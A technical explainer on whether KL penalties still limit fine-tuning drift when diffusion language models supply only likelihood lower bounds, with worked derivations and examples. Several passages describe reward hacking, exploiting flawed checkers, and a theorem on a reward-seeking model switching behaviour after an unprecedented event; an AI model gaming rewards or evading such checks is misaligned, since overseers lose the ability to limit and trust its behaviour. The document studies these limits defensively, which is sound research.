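# Does a KL penalty still limit drift when a language model's likelihoods are only bounded?

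## KL penalties and language models without exact likelihoods

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that discourages the model from moving far from an earlier version of itself. Developers use it when they fine-tune a model to score well on a reward, because training on reward alone can change much about the model's output that the reward does not measure. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Computing it requires the probability that each of the two models gives to a text. Most language models provide this probability exactly. Diffusion language models, a newer kind that can write many words at once, provide only a lower bound on it, and developers who want a KL penalty commonly use the bound in place of the probability.

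### The penalised objective

Fine-tuning by reward is a form of reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt x and writes a response y, a reward function r(x, y) scores the response, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check such as running a program or comparing an answer with the known one. In the standard form, which Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, take as their starting point, training maximises

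E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the trained model and the average E runs over responses that π itself writes. The reference model π_ref is a frozen model, usually the starting point of the fine-tuning. With the prompt left out of the notation, the divergence is

KL(π, π_ref) = E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)], with y drawn from π

and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. If the trained model gives a text a probability of 1 in 100 and the reference model gives it 1 in 1,000, that text contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Single texts can contribute negative amounts, but the average over all texts is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models agree everywhere. The coefficient β sets the price of departure: at β = 0.1, one more nat of divergence has to bring in at least 0.1 of extra reward to be worth it. With exact likelihoods, a small KL divergence limits how much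 more often the trained model can produce any given kind of output. That limit on drift, the true departure of the trained model's outputs from the reference model's, is what a developer gets for the reward given up.

All this presupposes that someone can compute log π(y). For an autoregressive model, which writes from left to right and picks each word given the words before it, this is easy. Take the text "she lives in Paris", and suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "lives" 0.05 after "she", "in" 0.6 after "she lives", and "Paris" 0.1 after that. The product is 0.0003, and log π(y) is the sum of the four logarithms, about −8.1. The sum is exact because the model has only one way of arriving at the text. It is also cheap: once the text exists, a single pass of the network yields all four probabilities. (Real models work on tokens, which are often fragments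 of words. The examples here treat each word as one token.)

### How a masked diffusion model writes

A masked diffusion language model learns by filling in blanks. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how training picks a masking level t at random between 0 and 1, replaces each token of a text with a mask symbol with probability t, and teaches the network to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. The network has little context at t = 0.9, so its predictions must be broad, while at t = 0.1 it has nearly the whole text.

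The model generates text by starting with a sequence made up entirely of masks and filling it in over several steps. It might produce "she lives in Paris" by filling in "in" first, then "Paris" with "in" already visible, then "she", and finally "lives". Another run could produce the same sentence by filling in "she" and "lives" together in one step and "in" and "Paris" in the next. The sampler is the rule that determines which positions to fill at each step and how to draw the tokens. A generation path is the whole sequence of partly masked texts and choices that leads to a finished text.

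The likelihood is hard to compute for long texts because the sampler can reach the same text by many paths. If it fills one position at a time, 24 orders lead to "she lives in Paris". If it may fill several at once, there are 75 paths. The probability that the model outputs the sentence, π(y), is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths. For the simplest sampler, which fills one position at a time in a uniformly random order, π(y) is the average over the 24 orders of the product of the four probabilities that the network gives along the way. Those orders pass through only 15 distinct incomplete texts, so running the network 15 times is enough to compute π(y) exactly. But the number of incomplete texts roughly doubles with each added word, and for 256 words it is about 10^77.

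Revealing the words from left to right and multiplying their conditional probabilities, as with an autoregressive model, avoids the sum. But the result is the probability under a sampler that fills positions strictly from left to right, and people do not normally run these models that way. Ou and colleagues call a token's left-to-right conditional probability ill-defined or hard to compute in a diffusion model, which is a problem because the common reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models are built from those conditionals.

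### The evidence lower bound

Statisticians have a standard way round a sum that is too long to compute. Let z stand for whatever lies hidden behind the text, in this case the generation path, so that π(y) is the sum of π(z, y) over all z. Choose any distribution q(z) over the paths that end in y, as long as it leaves out none that the model could take. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the sum into an average, and then

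log π(y) = log E_q[π(z, y) / q(z)] ≥ E_q[log π(z, y) − log q(z)] = L(y)

The middle step uses Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. L(y) is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO ("evidence" is an old name for the probability of the observed data). It is a plain average, so a few randomly drawn paths are enough to estimate it.

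For a masked diffusion model, q is the masking process from training, run in reverse. It reveals the N words of the text in a uniformly random order. The simple sampler above picks its order with the same probabilities, so the two cancel, and what remains is the log-probability of each word at the moment of its appearance, summed over the text and averaged over orders. Now sort the terms by how many words are still hidden. When l words are hidden, each of them is equally likely to come next, so that stage contributes the average log-probability of the hidden words. Adding up the N stages gives

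L(y) = average over l = 1, …, N of (N / l) · Σ log p(hidden word | visible words)

where the sum runs over the l hidden words and a further average runs over which l words those are. The factor N / l scales a few hidden words up to stand for the whole text. Ou and colleagues give this form and an equivalent one that uses the continuous masking level t and the weight 1/t. The version that counts words has the lower variance.

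In training, the average is taken over a random sample of maskings rather than all of them. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, a paper on reinforcement learning for diffusion models, mention four random maskings per text as a sample size that works in practice. The resulting estimate is noisy. Drawing more maskings reduces the noise, but the estimate converges to L(y), not to log π(y).

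The distance that remains is the bound gap, g(y) = log π(y) − L(y). A small case shows where it comes from. Suppose "she lives" already stands in the prompt and the model has to write "in Paris":

| Order of filling | First word | Second word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in", then "Paris" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| "Paris", then "in" | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.02 |

With both orders equally likely, the true probability is the ordinary average of the products, 0.05, so log π(y) is about −3.00. The ELBO averages the logarithms instead, which gives log 0.04, or about −3.22, leaving a gap of 0.22 nats. If the network had learned the language perfectly, there would be no gap, because the chain rule of probability gives the same product in any order. For this sampler, the gap therefore reflects how much the network's predictions conflict between one filling order and another. More generally, the gap g(y)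 is the KL divergence between q and the distribution of paths the model actually takes when it generates y.

In this derivation, π(y) is the probability that the random-order sampler generates y. Samplers used in practice usually start with the positions where the network is most confident. Tang, Jiang and colleagues count the mismatch between the two orders as a second source of error, separate from the gap.

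### Other models with only a bound

The Jensen step applies to any model whose likelihood requires summing over hidden variables, whether or not the model uses masks.

Reasoning models are one example, since they write a chain of thought c before giving an answer a to a prompt x. The log-probability of the chain and answer together is an exact sum over tokens, so a KL penalty on the full response raises no difficulty. The probability of the answer alone is harder to compute because many chains can lead to the same answer. Tang, Wang and colleagues treat the chain as a hidden variable and train on the bound E[log π(a | x, c)], with c drawn from the model itself. This bound is tight if every chain the model might write gives the answer the same probability. They reasonably do not expect this in practice, since the chain is meant to affect the answer. Anyone who wants to keep a model's answers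 near the reference while leaving its reasoning free therefore has the same problem as someone training a diffusion model, which is that the relevant likelihoods are only bounded.

Continuous diffusion models are another class of language model without exact likelihoods. They represent tokens as vectors, add Gaussian noise to the vectors, and learn to remove it. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) surveys the field. Some of these models are trained on a lower bound on the likelihood, as variational autoencoders are. Many other formulations do not readily give a likelihood estimate, so researchers often score the output with a separate autoregressive model, which introduces that model's biases. Almost all continuous diffusion language models also use self-conditioning, which feeds the network's previous prediction back in as an extra input. Dieleman thinks it fair to assume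 that this biases the modelled distribution in ways that are hard to understand, but says everyone uses it anyway because the samples are so much better.

Continuous models nearly disappeared from language research after 2023, but they are now back at a size where post-training matters. In October, *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) presented Sigma, with versions of 3 and 8 billion parameters. On 3 December, *Towards Training Your Language Flow Model from Scratch* (Rombach, 2026) presented FLUNG 8B, trained on about a trillion tokens by a related method, flow matching.

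### Diffusion language models in use in late 2026

Google's DiffusionGemma is the most prominent open release among discrete models. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced it on 10 June in *DiffusionGemma*. The DiffusionGemma Team (2026) converted it from an autoregressive Gemma 4 model and reports in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* that it has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time. It writes in blocks of 256 tokens, needs around 12 steps per block, and produces roughly 1,500 tokens a second on one H100 chip. Other systems include NVIDIA's open Nemotron Diffusion, as well as Mercury 2 and Gemini Diffusion, which are available through proprietary interfaces.

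DiffusionGemma starts each block as random tokens rather than masks, and it may revise any token in the block until the block is finished. This makes the likelihood even harder to compute, because a position can change several times, so a path to the final text is no longer just an order in which positions are filled. The model also uses self-conditioning. It generates blocks from left to right, so the log-likelihood of a long text is an exact sum over blocks, but each term is intractable.

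After supervised training, the team combined reinforcement learning with training the model to write in fewer steps. The combined score on two hard benchmarks of science questions and programming rose by 10 points, and the outputs became nearly half as long. The team's account of this stage describes the objective in words and gives no formula, so it doesn't show what, if anything, kept the model near its starting point.

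LLaDA 2.1, released in versions with 16 and 100 billion parameters, is better documented. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the reinforcement-learning stage in equations. It treats the log-likelihood of a sequence as intractable and uses the ELBO instead, computed block by block. The algorithm weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the batch. A clipping rule restrains each update by removing the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow range, but many small updates can still add up to a large departure over a long run. The published objective has no KL term to a fixed reference model, so the paper documents ELBO-based reinforcement learning at scale but not an ELBO-based KL penalty.

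The evidence on the penalty itself comes from smaller models. Ou and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B with a KL term computed from the ELBOs of the trained and reference models. LLaDA's average accuracy rose from 15.7% to 86.0% on Sudoku puzzles and from 18.7% to 81.0% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Gains of that size mean that the model's output on such prompts changed a great deal, as intended, but a KL term is supposed to keep other changes small.

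In *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026), Lu, Zhu and Clark trained DiffusionGemma further on mathematics, tool use and text-processing tasks. They judged policy likelihoods too unreliable to use, and instead anchored the model to an earlier checkpoint by comparing the two networks' token predictions at each position in partly noised texts. Each network computes these predictions exactly, so the comparison doesn't rely on a bound, but it no longer compares distributions over finished texts.

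Their results are mixed. Without the anchor, step-by-step accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge exam outside the training tasks, fell 0.71 points below the original model's. With the anchor, it was statistically indistinguishable from the original's, and the model kept nearly all of its gain in tool use. The mathematics score at the largest number of writing steps was still 3.45 points below that of the checkpoint the anchor was meant to preserve. The anchored run also lacked a small component that the unanchored run had, so they treat the anchor's effect as provisional.

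Researchers disagree about how much the bound matters. Ou and colleagues describe the ELBO as empirically tight and cite its success in evaluation and preference training. Tang, Jiang and colleagues call the gap "non-negligible" and cite work in which it degraded training or made it collapse. Both claims concern the bound on one model's likelihood. A KL penalty subtracts the bound for a frozen model from the bound for the model being trained, and the difference between two lower bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference. It is therefore unclear when, if ever, a small measured divergence implies small drift. A developer who measures a divergence of 2 nats at the end of a run needs to know whether the drift is also about 2 nats or could be 20.

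## What a KL limit guarantees when likelihoods are exact

With exact likelihoods, a limit on the KL divergence also limits how often the trained model can do something the reference model rarely does. If the reference model does something once in a million responses, a trained model at a divergence of 2 nats can do it in at most about 18% of responses, while one at 20 nats can do it in every response. Limits of this kind follow in a few lines from the definition of the KL divergence, and a divergence computed from bounds has to meet the same standard.

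### The optimum of the penalised objective

Both terms of the penalised objective are averages over texts y that the trained model writes, so they fit into one average:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref) = −β · E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β]

The last two terms in the bracket are, up to sign, the logarithm of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). These products do not add up to 1 over all texts, but dividing them by their sum Z turns them into a distribution:

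π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this definition the objective equals

β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) notes that this form comes from the objective, not from any particular training algorithm. The size of the second term is exactly how far an imperfectly trained model falls below the best possible value, so a model 3 nats from π* scores 3β below it. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the same identity for sequences of decisions.

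The optimal policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by a factor that grows exponentially with the text's reward. At this optimum, r(y) − β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every text y (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*). A text with more reward has its probability raised until the penalty cancels the extra reward.

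When the reference model assigns two texts the same probability, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on their rewards. At β = 0.1, a text whose reward is one point higher is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as the other, whether or not the reward measures the right thing. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, traces the problem to this dependence on reward.

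### How common a rare behaviour can become

Take any set of responses, such as those that contain working malware. Let ε be the probability that the reference model's response falls in the set, and p the probability that the trained model's does. Now forget everything about a response except whether it is in the set. Discarding detail can never increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions is at most the full one:

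p · log(p/ε) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL(π, π_ref)

The left side equals p · log(1/ε), minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, plus a small term that is never negative. The entropy is at most log 2. Dropping the small term and rearranging gives

p ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/ε)

For ε = one in a million, log(1/ε) is 13.8, and the formula limits p to 12.3% at 1 nat and 77.4% at 10 nats. Solving the two-outcome inequality numerically gives the exact limits, which are somewhat tighter:

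| KL divergence (nats) | ε = 1 in 100 | ε = 1 in a million | ε = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 58.1% | 17.9% | 11.4% |
| 5 | no limit | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| 10 | no limit | 76.3% | 51.6% |
| 20 | no limit | no limit | 97.1% |

A model can reach these limits by producing responses in the set with probability p while keeping the reference model's relative probabilities within the set and outside it. The limit disappears at −log ε nats, which is enough for the model to produce a response in the set every time. *ThinkSafe* (2026) proves this last result for the case where the set contains the safe responses and the aim is to stay inside it.

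The guarantee is weak because it depends on ε, the behaviour's probability under the reference model, only through a logarithm. With a limit of 1 nat, a behaviour can go from one in a million to 9.5%, which makes it 95,000 times as common. Making it a thousand times rarer in the reference model only lowers the limit to 5.9%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training against faulty automatic checkers, therefore guarantees a low rate of exploitation only when the divergence and the reference model's own rate are both small.

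That rate, ε, is also hard to establish. If a million sampled responses include no cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is below about three in a million.

### How far an average score can move

The same algebra limits the change in any average. Put an arbitrary score f in place of the reward and write λ for 1/β. Since the objective can never exceed β · log Z,

E_π[f] ≤ (KL(π, π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λ · f)]) / λ for every λ > 0

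where E_π and E_ref are averages over the trained and the reference model's texts. This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound, and the best λ depends on how f is distributed under the reference model. If its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average can rise by at most σ · √(2 · KL). That is 2σ at 2 nats and 6.3σ at 20.

A score between 0 and 1 always satisfies the condition with σ = 1/2. The result is Pinsker's inequality, which holds in both directions:

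|E_π[f] − E_ref[f]| ≤ √(KL/2)

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to limit the change in a model's average harmfulness. The inequality guarantees that a score changes by at most 10 percentage points only if the divergence is no more than 0.02 nats, and from 2 nats upwards it permits any change. The two-outcome inequality gives a much tighter limit for rare behaviours. At 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality would let a one-in-a-million behaviour rise to 10%, while the exact limit is 0.3%.

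All of these bounds need the divergence between whole responses. For an autoregressive model, this is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over texts from the trained model (*Sparse but Critical*, 2026). A logged value of 0.01 nats per token therefore amounts to 10 nats for a 1,000-token response.

These guarantees also hold only for the prompts on which the KL was measured. An average of 1 nat can come from 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a case where the training penalty used one prompt format but the safety question concerned plain chat, so the small logged divergences did not limit how much the rate of unsafe answers in plain chat could change. Training can move a model's weights a long way in directions that barely affect its responses to the training prompts, and such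 changes add almost nothing to the penalty.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

The Donsker–Varadhan bound gives no finite limit when E_ref[exp(λ · f)] is infinite for every λ > 0. This happens when f has a heavy upper tail, meaning that the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit does not bound the average reward when the reward has such a tail under the reference model. For any target M and any δ > 0, some model has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below δ.

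The construction moves a little probability to very high rewards. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t from 1 upwards. Rewards above 1,000 then have probability one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds about 15 points to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 instead also adds about 15 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The KL divergence needed for the same gain keeps shrinking as the threshold rises.

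The theorem carries over to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. It becomes a safety problem when the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and not from true quality. The reward can then grow without limit while true quality stays at the reference model's level. Kwa and his co-authors call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also show that if error and true quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimum's true quality grow without bound. The doubtful assumption is independence, which they concede seems not to hold in practice.

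Their measurements suggest that the heavy-tailed case is uncommon in existing reward models. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences and found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have increased KL divergence by 13.35 nats and reward by only about 0.026 points. They did not search the whole space, so more exploitable sequences may exist.

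The theorem does not apply when the reward has a fixed range. Developers often train diffusion language models on such rewards, including pass-or-fail rewards for puzzles, mathematics and code. Ordinary reward hacking is still possible, since a faulty checker can give full marks to a bad answer.

### Charging for the ratio instead of its logarithm

The cheap manoeuvre works because KL averages the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), which grows slowly. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

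χ²(π, π_ref) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1

In the example above, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the move to rewards beyond 1,000 and about 100 million for the move to rewards beyond a million, so the penalty is now larger for moves further out.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues for chi-squared on statistical grounds. In its setting, a developer learns a reward from a fixed set of n human comparisons between pairs of the reference model's responses. This reward is accurate on the kind of text the reference model writes, but may be less accurate on what the trained model writes. The average size of the error on the trained model's texts is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error on the reference model's texts.

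The χPO algorithm is a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty implicit in DPO. The main theorem shows that, with a suitable β, the trained model's true reward falls short of that of any other model π′ by at most an amount proportional to √((1 + χ²(π′, π_ref))/n). This bound is small for every model that the comparisons cover well. The guarantees for ordinary DPO instead depend on the worst-covered model in the family, even if that model is irrelevant.

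The theorem assumes that human choices depend on true reward through a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that rewards have a fixed range, that the model family contains the optimum, and that the rewards implied by models in the family are bounded. Its constant grows exponentially with the reward range. These conditions fit preference training better than training against an automatic checker, whose flaws do not shrink as n grows.

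With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the probability of a text at the optimum can grow by a factor of up to about 22,000 under a KL penalty. Under the mixed penalty, the factor is about 11, up to a constant.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) responds to the catastrophic Goodhart result with a related remedy. It replaces KL with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1, which approaches KL as α falls to 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. For any fixed Rényi divergence, the paper's theorem bounds the gain in average reward, provided the probability of rewards beyond t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some θ > 0.

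That condition admits many heavy tails but not power laws such as the 1/t³ example. For those, a chi-squared limit still bounds the change in average reward by √(χ² · variance), provided the reward's variance is finite. Zhang and colleagues' cap also does not shrink to zero with the divergence, and it applies to the measured reward, not true quality. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the measured reward closer to a more trusted reward than a KL penalty did. The researchers deliberately made some of the rewards heavy-tailed because common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

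A chi-squared limit restricts rare behaviours much more tightly than a KL limit does. It implies p ≤ √(ε · (1 + χ²)), where ε is the behaviour's probability under the reference model and p is its probability under the trained model. If the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6 nats, a one-in-a-million behaviour can reach at most 1% of responses, whereas a KL divergence of 4.6 nats allows 38%. However, the chi-squared divergence is more sensitive to errors in the likelihoods. Overestimating log π(y) by 2 nats adds 2 to that text's contribution to the KL average, but multiplies its chi-squared ratio by 7.4.

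### When the reference model is only an imitation

Every bound so far compares the trained model with the reference model. A developer may care more about keeping the trained model close to the people whose writing the reference model imitates, assuming those people would never do certain things. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model can stay close to the reference model without staying close to those people.

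KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two small divergences do not guarantee a small third one. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, the imitation takes it with probability 0.01, and the trained model copies the imitation exactly. The person's divergence from the imitation is about 0.01 nats, and the trained model's divergence from the imitation is 0. But the trained model's divergence from the person is infinite, because the model sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

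The main theorem shows how a reward-seeking model could exploit this. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people act normally until event E, then maximise the reward. If E has never happened, no past data count against this hypothesis. Once E happens, a trained model can switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking with a divergence roughly equal to the length of the program that describes the reward, the event and the desired level of success.

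More training data does not directly help, because the bound grows only as simple unprecedented events run out, which happens extremely slowly. The conclusion matters if near-maximal reward is dangerous, as the paper assumes. Real language models are not ideal imitators, so the theorem describes a mechanism but does not predict a number for any of them.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the mechanism by training a model to play a teacher in conversations of 256 tokens, with Mixtral-8x7B as both the student and the reference model. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. They built a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats into the architecture, so the trained model could not exceed it.

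With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and once the teacher had gone silent, staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, it went silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat model's in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat model's in 88.7%.

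This does not contradict the rare-behaviour bound. A KL budget of 10 nats lets a model routinely do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and his co-authors doubt that teachers stay silent in this way in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that the reference model overestimates how likely simple, repetitive behaviour is. The experiment does not show a model waiting for an unprecedented event.

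They propose a more pessimistic reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it and assigns the remaining probability to asking a human for help. With high probability, a policy that stays close to this model is at least as close to the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference model for a language model.

### A price and a ceiling

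A KL constraint limits the divergence directly. A KL penalty subtracts β from the objective for each nat of divergence, so the resulting divergence depends on the reward as well as on β. Maximising reward under a binding KL limit produces the same exponential formula as the penalty, with β at whatever value makes the divergence meet the limit. But the bounds above take the divergence as their input, and a developer who chooses β does not know in advance what divergence will result.

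A flawed checker might give a reward of 1 to responses that exploit its flaw and 0 to all others. If the reference model exploits the flaw in one of every million responses, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 exploits it in 2.2% of responses, with a divergence of 0.19 nats. Halving β to 0.05 raises these figures to 99.8% and 13.8 nats, a jump that can't be predicted from β alone.

A fixed penalty coefficient β limits KL when rewards have a limited range. If a model scores at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective, its penalty cannot exceed its gain in reward, so its KL is at most that gain divided by β. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, which is too loose to keep a one-in-a-million behaviour rare. Cohen and his co-authors chose a hard limit on KL after failing to find a coefficient that worked. Once the model found a strategy with enough reward,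 the penalty was "swamped and ignored", and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the model from learning at all.

Large training runs also use the penalty to keep training stable. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained model with a trillion parameters to reason about mathematics without human-written solutions. They tested the penalty on a smaller, related model with 104 billion parameters. Without the penalty, the log-probabilities computed by the training software drifted ever further from those computed by the software that generated the responses. The variety of the model's output collapsed, and eventually the reward did too. With the penalty, the two sets of log-probabilities stayed close, the output stayed varied, and the reward rose steadily.

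This is good evidence that a KL penalty can stabilise training, but the run gives no comparable evidence that the model stayed near its starting point. The coefficient was only 0.0001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest checkpoint every 400 steps. The second stage started from the original model fine-tuned on the first stage's best responses, and it had no KL penalty. Accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics contest still rose from 88.1% to 92.5%.

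Replacing the reference model removes the guaranteed limit on divergence from the original reference. Suppose a model moves 1 nat from its reference, the developer resets the reference to the current model, and the model moves 1 nat again. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability can reach 9.5% in the first period and 68% in the second. In that case, the logged divergence never exceeds 1 nat, but the divergence from the original model is at least 8.7 nats.

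## How lower bounds distort the measured divergence

The logged KL divergence of a diffusion language model can be misleading even when the reference model never changes. It is the difference between two lower bounds, which fall below their log-likelihoods by amounts that can differ. The logged value can therefore be larger or smaller than the true divergence, or even negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

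### The gap identity

By the definition of the bound gap, the trained model's ELBO is L_π(y) = log π(y) − g_π(y), and the reference model's is L_ref(y) = log π_ref(y) − g_ref(y). Subtracting one from the other gives, for any text y,

L_π(y) − L_ref(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y) + g_ref(y) − g_π(y)

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper that adapts a preference-training method to diffusion models, calls the left side the ELBO margin and uses it in place of the log-likelihood ratio. Averaging over texts that the trained model writes turns the two log-likelihoods into the true KL divergence:

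measured divergence = KL(π, π_ref) + E[g_ref] − E[g_π]

The same average appears in the GDSD paper, where Tang and colleagues derive a training objective whose regularisation term is the expected ELBO difference over the trained model's own texts. (Their comparison model is a mixture of the reference model and the latest version of the trained one.)

Both gaps in the identity are averages over the trained model's texts. The reference model is frozen, so its gap on any particular text stays fixed, but its average gap changes as the trained model generates different texts. Even if the bound is tight on the reference model's own texts, it may therefore be loose on the trained model's texts.

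The true divergence can be 20 nats when the measured divergence is only 2, if the trained model's average gap exceeds the reference model's by 18 nats. Over 256 words, that excess is 0.07 nats per word. In the earlier example, the two words "in Paris" had a gap of 0.22 nats, or 0.11 per word.

An excess of this size is easy to miss in the likelihood-based evaluations that Ou and colleagues cite as evidence of a tight bound. If a 256-word text has a log-likelihood of −500 nats, an error of 18 nats is less than 4% of that magnitude, but nine times a divergence of 2 nats.

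### Replacing one likelihood at a time

Suppose a developer knows log π(y) exactly but has only an ELBO for the reference model, as happens when an autoregressive model is trained with a KL penalty toward a diffusion model. The trained model's gap is then zero, so the measured divergence equals the true one plus E[g_ref] and is never too low. If it measures 2 nats, the true divergence is at most 2 nats, and every limit calculated from the KL divergence still holds. But the penalty also includes E[g_ref], which isn't drift, so the model may gain less reward than it could.

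The opposite happens when a developer converts an autoregressive model into a diffusion model and penalises departure from the original. The reference likelihood is exact, but the trained model has only an ELBO. The measured divergence equals the true divergence minus E[g_π], so it can only be too low. If the measured value is 2 nats, the true divergence is at least 2 nats, but the measurement gives no upper limit.

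When both models have only ELBOs, their errors in the measured divergence have opposite signs and cancel if the average gaps are equal. This happens at the start of fine-tuning, when the two models are the same network and so have the same gap on every text. The measured divergence is then correctly zero.

Ou and colleagues hide the same positions when they estimate the trained and reference models' ELBOs, which removes much of the random noise from the difference. But a gap remains between each ELBO and the true log-likelihood, and sharing masks does not keep the two gaps equal. Each gap depends on how much the network's predictions conflict between filling orders, and the two networks differ once training begins.

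The usual reinforcement learning objective does not stop the gap between the trained model's ELBO and its true log-likelihood from changing. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small by maximising the ELBO on real text. Reinforcement learning replaces that objective with a reward that depends only on the finished text, regardless of how much the model's predictions conflict across different token orders.

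### A two-token model with a negative divergence

A model of two-letter texts, where each letter is A or B, is small enough to compute everything exactly. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to compare upper and lower bounds, and *DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to follow the gap during training. The probabilities below are made up for illustration and do not come from a training run.

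The reference model gives each letter a probability of 1/2, whatever is already visible. The trained model's preference depends on which position it fills first:

- On an empty text, it puts A in position 1 with probability 0.99, or B in position 2 with probability 0.99.
- With A in position 1, it puts A in position 2 with probability 0.99. With B in position 2, it puts B in position 1 with probability 0.99.
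- After an unlikely opening, B in position 1 or A in position 2, it chooses the remaining letter with equal probabilities.

Filling position 1 first therefore gives AA a probability of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, AB 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and BA and BB 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 each. Filling position 2 first gives BB 0.9801, AB 0.0099, and AA and BA 0.005 each. The sampler picks either order with probability 1/2, so π(y) is the average of the two:

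| Text | Position 1 first | Position 2 first | π(y) | log π(y) | L_π(y) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.9801 | 0.0050 | 0.49255 | −0.708 | −2.659 | 1.951 |
| AB | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | −4.615 | −4.615 | 0 |
| BA | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | −5.298 | −5.298 | 0 |
| BB | 0.0050 | 0.9801 | 0.49255 | −0.708 | −2.659 | 1.951 |

The ELBO averages the logarithms instead of the probabilities. For AA, that is (log 0.9801 + log 0.005)/2 = (−0.020 − 5.298)/2 = −2.659.

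The reference model gives every text a probability of 1/4 in either order, so its log-likelihood and its ELBO are both −1.386, and its gap is zero. AA and BB together make up 0.9851 of the trained model's output. The true KL divergence is

0.9851 × (−0.708 + 1.386) + 0.0099 × (−4.615 + 1.386) + 0.005 × (−5.298 + 1.386) = 0.668 − 0.032 − 0.020 = 0.62 nats (0.617 before rounding)

Replacing log π(y) with L_π(y) changes only the terms for AA and BB:

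0.9851 × (−2.659 + 1.386) − 0.032 − 0.020 = −1.254 − 0.032 − 0.020 = −1.31 nats (−1.305 before rounding)

The identity gives the same result. The trained model's average gap is 0.9851 × 1.951 = 1.922, and 0.617 + 0 − 1.922 = −1.305.

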